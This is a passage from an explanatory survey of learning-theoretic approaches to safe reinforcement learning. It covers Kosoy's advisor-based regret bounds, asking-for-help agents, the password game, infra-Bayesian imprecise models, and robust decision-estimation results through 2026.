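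Reg < C · [N^6 · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, and t̄ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. Kosoy does not specify the constant C.

With C = 1, 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9, the expression in square brackets is 10^6 × 2.303 × 12 × 10, or about 2.76 × 10^8, and its fourth root is about 129. For the bound to guarantee regret below 0.01, (1−γ)^(1/4) must be below 0.01/129, which requires a horizon of about 2.8 × 10^16 steps, or almost 900 million years for an agent that acts once a second. At horizons below about 280 million steps, the bound is above 1, the highest regret possible, so it doesn't limit the agent's regret at all.

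Part of this comes from the factor of N between the average over the hypotheses and each environment. The average alone falls below 0.01 at a horizon of about 3 × 10^12 steps. The horizon for the full guarantee grows roughly as N^6, so each additional bit of description, which doubles the number of hypotheses, makes it about 64 times longer. An agent with ten hypotheses would probably learn much faster than the bound guarantees. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely with a little help, but the bound is far too loose to certify a practical system, let alone one with a nearly universal class of hypotheses.

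The assumption that the advisor is sane is also stronger than it looks, because the definition covers every state, including those that only a powerful AI could bring about and that no human understands. A person who is sane in familiar situations may not be sane in those.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent has finitely many states, while a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved a bound for infinitely many states, with irreversible transitions and no resets. Each state is a point in n-dimensional space, and the agent can ask a mentor to demonstrate what to do.

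Their central assumption is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. If the agent in state s takes the action the mentor would take in another state s′, rather than the one the mentor would take in s, the probabilities of the next state change by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. The agent must also know a class of policies that is simple enough to learn and contains the mentor's policy.

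The agent asks the mentor for help on a small, random fraction of steps and uses the answers to learn a rule that predicts the mentor's actions. Before it follows the rule, it looks for an earlier state within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)) of the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rule makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) errors over T steps. Each error adds at most L · T^(−1/(n+1)) to the risk of disaster, because the agent only follows the rule near a state where the same action was right. The total added risk is therefore of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows. A disaster loses the agent at most T steps of reward, so total regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions the agent asks is of the same order.

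*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by Plaut and others, proved that the total added risk can go to zero, a much stronger guarantee than the average risk per step going to zero. The guarantee does not cover reward, so an agent that stayed safe but accomplished nothing would satisfy it.

| | Leike and colleagues | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
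| Environments | any countable class | N decision processes with finitely many states | decision processes with infinitely many states |
| Protection from traps | the true environment is recoverable | an advisor who never enters traps | a mentor whose advice carries over to similar states |
| Benchmark | the best policy | the best policy | the mentor |
| Total regret over T steps | grows more slowly than T, with no rate | order T^(3/4) | order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms |
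| Requests for help | none | order T^(1/4) | order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

With one dimension, Plaut and colleagues match Kosoy's regret rate, though their agent asks for help far more often. With ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22. If we set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms, average regret falls to 0.01 after 10^8 steps with one dimension and after 10^44 steps with ten. A useful description of a real situation would have far more than ten dimensions.

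Kosoy's agent can end up much better than its advisor, but it needs a short list of hypotheses and has to update their probabilities exactly. The agent of Plaut and colleagues needs no hypotheses and never sees a reward, but it only learns to do about as well as its mentor. If the mentor walks into traps, the agent can follow without incurring any regret. This agent also has to measure perfectly how far it is from earlier states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

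### Traps without an advisor

An agent with no advisor could aim for Bayes-optimality. Efficient algorithms approach it for decision processes with few states, provided there are no traps. With traps, even approximating it is NP-hard, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether the problem is even harder than that. The paper also proposes studying how much of the possible improvement over a baseline policy an efficient algorithm can guarantee.

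The same report outlines two other approaches, neither supported by a full theorem. In the first, the agent starts with some actions it knows are safe. Exploring these may reveal more safe actions, which it can then explore in turn. The aim is a guarantee relative to the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way. However, an agent with a rich prior can rarely be certain that a new action is safe, and if it sometimes acts without that certainty, it probably can't be proved optimal.

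In the second approach, the agent can act in the world and also run programs and observe their outputs. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error even if the outside world is full of traps. It would then use this knowledge to plan better and possibly to improve its own method of learning.

### The password game

For environments without traps, Kosoy had hoped for a regret bound of order K^a · τ^b · T^d, where a, b and d are constants and d is below 1. K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, and τ is the environment's diameter, the time needed to travel between the two states furthest apart. The hope was reasonable because in slot-machine problems regret can grow with only the square root of the information the agent has to learn.

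A simple game rules this out. The agent types an n-bit password, one bit per step. It starts again if the password is wrong, and receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it likes if the password is right. No mistake is permanent, and both K and τ are of order n. But the agent learns nothing from a wrong password except that it was wrong, so it needs about 2^(n−1) attempts on average. For n = 20, that is 524,288 attempts of 20 steps each, or about 10.5 million steps, compared with 20 steps for an agent that knew the password.

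With a = b = 1, d = 1/2 and K = τ = n, the hoped-for bound allows a regret of about 1.3 million after 10.5 million steps when n = 20. An agent that tries the passwords in order will have lost about 7.9 million on average by then, 6 times as much. For n = 40, at the corresponding point halfway through the list, the agent has lost about 2,200 times what the bound allows. Because the number of passwords grows exponentially with n, neither a larger constant nor higher powers of K and τ would make the bound hold. Hutter's example of one rewarded action among N had already ruled out a polynomial bound in K alone. The password game has only two actions and the agent can always start again, so adding the diameter to the bound doesn't help.

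One response is to exclude such games. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites work by Ronca and De Giacomo on a related class of environments. They assume that an agent acting at random has a good chance of reaching every state. The password game violates this assumption, because random typing finds a 20-bit password only about once in a million attempts. Kosoy considers the assumption too restrictive in general, though a useful start.

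Kosoy proposes separating what an intelligent agent should be able to work out from what it could only guess. The rules of the game have a structure that an agent can learn, but the password is arbitrary, so failing to guess it doesn't show a lack of intelligence. As with the hidden coin in the two-button example, regret depends on which uncertainties count as ignorance and which as chance, and Kosoy wants a principled way to decide which are which.

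The tool for this is sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics. The sophistication of a string x, written P, is the length of the shortest program p that produces x from some input y, where the lengths of p and y add up to at most K + c bits. Here K is the length of the shortest description of x, and c is the number of extra bits allowed. A string of 1,000 coin flips has very low sophistication, because p can be a short program that prints its input. In the password game, p contains the rules and y contains the password.

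Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of order

P^a · 2^(q(K + c − P)) · τ^b · T^d

where q is another constant. The structured part of the description enters only as a power, while the exponential applies to the random part. If q = 1, ten random bits would multiply the bound by about 1,000, but doubling the amount of structure would multiply it only by 2^a.

This formula is a conjecture about the form a theorem might take, and there appears to be no published proof. Kosoy leaves the constants open, suggesting only that c might be the logarithm of K. The formula also treats all random facts alike. A wall with a fixed pattern of 1,000 random tiles would multiply the bound by about 2^(1000q), although an agent could learn the pattern by looking at it. A more general version in the same report might avoid this by averaging regret over a family of environments and adding a factor for the family's dimension,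 which measures how hard its members are to tell apart by acting in them. With a suitable definition, the dimension would be small for tiles and enormous for passwords, but researchers have not yet settled on a definition for reinforcement learning.

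## Guarantees when the world is too complex to model

Posterior sampling and Kosoy's delegating agent both require the true environment to be among their hypotheses, which is almost never the case for an agent with limited computing power.

### Why the guarantees lapse

The world is too complex to be one of the agent's hypotheses because it contains the agent, which is also the reason for Kosoy's complaint about irreflexivity. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the limit comes from planning. An agent has to work out how it would act if a hypothesis were true, and this usually requires enough computing power to simulate the hypothesis. A faster computer doesn't remove the limit, because the agent running on it is also part of the world.

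*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the same problem for two learners who play against each other. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against the whole class may have to lie outside it. At least one learner then faces an opponent it considered impossible.

When the world is too complex for an agent to model, learning theorists call the problem nonrealizable. The agent's prior gives the true environment zero weight, so a bound on Bayesian regret doesn't limit the agent's regret in that environment.

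The following example adapts one from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. At each step an agent sees a 0 or a 1, and loses 2 points if it sees a 1. It also loses 1 point whenever it chooses action B instead of action A. Its choices have no effect on what it sees, so it should always choose A. Under each of its hypotheses, the observations are independent flips of a coin with a fixed probability of a 1. One policy plays B for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to A forever at the first deviation. Coin flips rarely alternate for long, so the policy's total regret is at most about 2.2 points under any hypothesis. But if the observations always alternate, the policy loses an extra point at every step.

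A Bayes-optimal agent with these hypotheses would always play A, but richer hypotheses can mislead it too. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long period of reward if the agent plays B until a certain date. With a suitable prior, the agent complies. The reward doesn't come, and the observations then spell out another promise. The agent can waste a substantial share of its life this way, although none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

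That prior is contrived, and simplicity priors may do better. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that if every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, a version of Solomonoff's predictor learns this, even when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. They left open whether it also learns the right probability when the even-numbered bits are random. Their theorem covers only prediction, and an agent that also acts might still respond to promises of large future rewards.

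### Models that leave part of the world open

The 2018 agenda proposed giving agents incomplete hypotheses, which describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open. A person can similarly learn that a hot stove burns without having a theory of the rest of the kitchen. The agent judges a policy by its worst case over whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Appel and Kosoy began publishing the resulting theory, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences in 1989, and infra-Bayesianism adds an account of how an agent learns which of many incomplete models is true.

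An imprecise model M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. An environment fits M if its actual distribution always lies in this set, whatever has happened before. The guaranteed reward of an action, written f^M(a), is its lowest expected reward over the set. The regret of a policy π against M over T steps is

Reg_M(π) = max over environments that fit M of [T · max over a of f^M(a) − expected total reward of π]

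The model of two slot machines in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) is a small example. The first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every pull, even in response to the agent's behaviour. The second machine has the best guarantee, an expected 0.4 per pull, so the benchmark for 1,000 pulls is 400. An agent that always uses the second machine has a regret of 0. An agent that always uses the first may earn only 300, so its regret is 100. Missing a lucky streak on the other machine doesn't add to either agent's regret, because the model offers no way to predict one.

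Using an imprecise model doesn't necessarily fix the flaw in the policy that plays B while the observations alternate. If the model allows any observation at every step, the worst case for an agent that plays A is that every observation is 1, which gives a loss of 2 per step. In the alternating world, the flawed policy loses an average of 1 per step from the observations and another 1 from playing B. Its average loss is therefore also 2 per step, so it has no regret against this model.

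A more informative model can give a useful guarantee even if it doesn't fully describe the world. Suppose the 1s appear exactly at the square-free steps (those whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1), and a flawed policy plays B as long as this pattern lasts. The agent has no hypothesis about square-free numbers, but it has a model that predicts a 0 at every step divisible by 4 or 9 and makes no prediction about the others. Under this model a 1 can appear on at most two thirds of steps, so an agent that plays A loses at most 1.33 per step. About 61 per cent of numbers are square-free, so the flawed policy loses 1.22 per step from the observations and 1 from playing B. Its regret is therefore about 0.89 per step, and no policy with low regret against this model can have the flaw.

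This protection weakens when events turn out better than every model allows. *Performance guarantees* describes an agent that knows stoves burn and expects the worst from everything else. If enough good things happen that no model explains, such as the rain stopping or the agent finding a coin, low regret no longer rules out touching the stove. One could add models that cap the average loss from everything unrelated to stoves, but the average needs a time frame. Longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would refute models with any fixed time frame, and averaging over the agent's whole life would make the model depend on the discount factor, which breaks the definition of learnability. *Performance guarantees* calls the general guarantees available in infra-Bayesian theory "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones.

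Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps either. An ordinary environment is a special case of an imprecise model, with a single distribution for each action, so the two-button class remains unlearnable.

The usual alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a given set. This works well for prediction, but Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning it usually requires an impractical amount of data.

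### How hard is a class of imprecise models to learn?

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy developed a general theory of regret against imprecise models, which they call robust models. Their theory builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced in 2021 for ordinary models.

Suppose an agent's current guess about the environment is G, and it chooses actions with probabilities p. Some models in its class H differ so little from G on those actions that the results will barely tell them apart. The coefficient is the largest regret per round under any of these models, if the agent chooses p to make that regret as small as possible:

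dec_ε(H, G) = min over p of max over M of [max over a of f^M(a) − average of f^M(a) under p]

The maximum is over the models whose average squared Hellinger distance from G under p is at most ε². Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Suppose an agent faces two slot machines that both appear to pay half the time. If it pulls each equally often, it could overlook an advantage of about 2ε in one of them and lose about ε per pull, so the coefficient is about ε. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 machines, of which one always pays and the rest never do, and let G be the guess that none pays. The coefficient is 0.999 as long as ε² is at least 1/1,000, because the agent is unlikely to have tried the right machine. Since ε is roughly 1/√T over T rounds, regret grows as √T with the two machines, and is close to its maximum for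 about the first thousand rounds with the 1,000 machines.

Appel and Kosoy change this definition in three ways:

- Distance becomes one-sided. If the set of distributions in the guess lies inside the model's set, the distance is zero, because nothing the agent expects to see could refute the model.
- The agent compares the model's guarantee with the reward that its guess predicts, since the environment may pay more than the model's worst case.
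- The cutoff at ε becomes gradual, so a model at twice the permitted squared distance counts with half weight.

Their algorithm gets a new guess from an estimator in each round, chooses the action probabilities that minimise the coefficient, and discards models that have accumulated too much error. For every model in the class that fits the environment,

Reg ≤ 2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

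Here dec_ε(H) is the coefficient for the least favourable guess. The first term is the regret from having to explore and earn reward at the same time. It depends on β, a limit on the estimator's total squared error over all rounds. The second term, α, limits how far the estimator's total predicted reward can exceed the total reward received. Ordinary models don't need a separate term for this, because accurate predictions cannot stay too high for long. But suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model but too high by 0.1 in every round. The last term accounts for the probability δ that the estimator exceeds its limits, in which case the agent might lose everything.

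The estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor with some initial wealth, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the model. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the odds overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that no outcome changes the bettors' total wealth. If the odds kept conflicting with a true model, its bettor would eventually own more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible. Therefore, β is at most ln(2N/δ) for N models, regardless of the number of rounds, and α is of order √T.

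For 1,000 models, a million rounds and a δ of one in a million, β is about 21 and ε is about 0.0046. If the coefficient equals ε, the three terms are about 9,300, 6,900 and 2, so average regret is at most about 0.016 per round. This guarantee is far more useful than the one for Kosoy's delegating agent, but the setting is easier because the model's guarantees are the same in every round and a mistake cannot lower them.

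The matching lower bound is weaker. Ignoring the cost of estimation and logarithmic factors, the results compare as follows:

| The coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds are still enough to characterise what Appel and Kosoy call learnability, which requires regret of order T^q for some q below 1. This is stricter than requiring average regret to vanish, since regret of order T/ln T would fail it. The algorithm achieves such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimator's errors grow slowly enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm does. The classical theory also has a gap between its upper and lower bounds. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation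 Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) attributes it to the difficulty of estimating the model, which only the upper bound includes.

### Two applications

In robust linear bandits, each model is a set of linear constraints on outcome probabilities, described by Z unknown numbers. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved a regret bound of order Z²√T over T rounds, with further factors for the number and geometry of the constraints. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z. With Z = 100, this makes the bound 100 times smaller and reduces the number of rounds needed for a given average regret by a factor of 10,000. Neither bound depends on the number of actions.

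The other application is to robust Markov decision processes, which allow a set of distributions over the next state and reward for each state and action. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithms. In 2021, Tian and co-authors had proved a bound of order H²(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where one factor of H comes from a different scaling of rewards. With rewards scaled equally, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions, and 2 × 10^14 for 100 states and 2 actions. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 per episode after 2 billion episodes, and the old one after 20 billion.

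The proof uses models that are even less complete than the ones the agent has to learn. For each state, they specify one recommended action and a single prediction about it, without constraining the results of other actions. Every model in the original class has such a simplified counterpart, which is true whenever the original is. Low regret against the counterpart implies low regret against the original.

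The environment resets after each episode, so a disaster can ruin at most one episode. The world must also have few enough states to list, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

### The first experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues released what they describe as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary prior over two slot machines, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

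They then used the two machines with payout ranges of 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, so it can lose at most 0.3 per pull compared with an expert who knows the actual probabilities. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that the probabilities were at one particular corner of the permitted range, and one that always chooses the first machine can lose 0.5 per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage comes largely from the choice of these agents for comparison, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that their agent's worst-case regret still grows in proportion to time.

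In another test, one machine paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, the machine that paid out more often could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
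| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in dangerous worlds, and avoided the losses of one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times higher. Whether its caution is worth the extra regret depends on how common the danger is, which the agent does not estimate.

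Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, with 1 point in the open box and 10 or nothing in the closed one. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switched at exactly that accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* had shown that agents which learn the value of each action can't settle on a policy that stops being optimal once they adopt it. Taking only the closed box is such a policy, because an agent that reliably does so would always gain a point by taking both. But the infra-Bayesian agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. These experiments show that the mathematics can run as a program and how much reward the agent loses by being cautious, but they can't show that an agent would learn useful partial models of a complicated world.

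### The missing prior

A general agent also needs a suitable collection of models and weights for them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this a frugal universal prior. Its requirements are much the same as Kosoy's three conditions from 2018, but they explicitly require that an agent can find a good policy for each hypothesis in reasonable time.

Decision processes with few states meet the computational requirements but are far too simple. A hundred objects with ten possible conditions each have 10^100 joint states, so a regret bound that grows with the cube of the number of states is worthless. The programs in AIXI's prior can describe almost anything, but they may run for an enormous time or never stop.

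Kosoy hopes to find a language that builds large models from small parts in a way that planning algorithms can exploit. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three starting points:

- Compositional polytope-MDPs combine parts that don't interact and stack slow processes on fast ones. An agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, but regret bounds are still to come.
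- String machines build automata from diagrams. The full language can express any computation, so researchers would have to restrict it.
- Infra-Bayesian logic combines logical formulas with imprecise probabilities. Its higher-order version, the more natural one for this purpose, still lacks a complete definition.

Transformers and other deep learning systems may already learn with a prior of this kind. Kosoy gives research on this possibility lower priority, partly because many academics already study deep learning theory and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable.

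### The work in 2026

Kosoy and Pathak's paper, published in October 2026, gives the first efficient algorithm for a class of robust linear bandits. The possible actions and outcomes each form a ball, and unknown linear equations link the action to the average outcome. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of combinations it has evidence for. It chooses the action with the best worst case, treating outcomes as less plausible the further they lie outside the ellipsoid. It repeats this action until the average result is too far outside, then enlarges the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid grows only about log T times, and each round of learning adds about √T regret, so total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a lower power of T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

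Kosoy and Pathak had a bound of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T using their notes. For a million pulls, that lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes) or giving the set of actions flat faces. Even an agent that knows the true model then cannot efficiently find the best action unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is hard. A feasible prior will therefore need more structure than linearity.

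Much of this work comes from the group CORAL. Kosoy's undated request on the funding site Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes CORAL as a team of two, Kosoy and Appel, looking for a third researcher. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, from sources including the British research agency ARIA and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The request raised nothing on the site, but by October 2026 Pathak was also working at CORAL, and Pathak's paper with Kosoy had support from ARIA and the funder Coefficient Giving.

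The request lists three areas of work: learning that exploits how the world is built from parts, agents that learn by running programs, and several agents learning about one another. Kosoy and Pathak also leave open whether their methods can produce an efficient algorithm for the episodic problems Appel and Kosoy studied.
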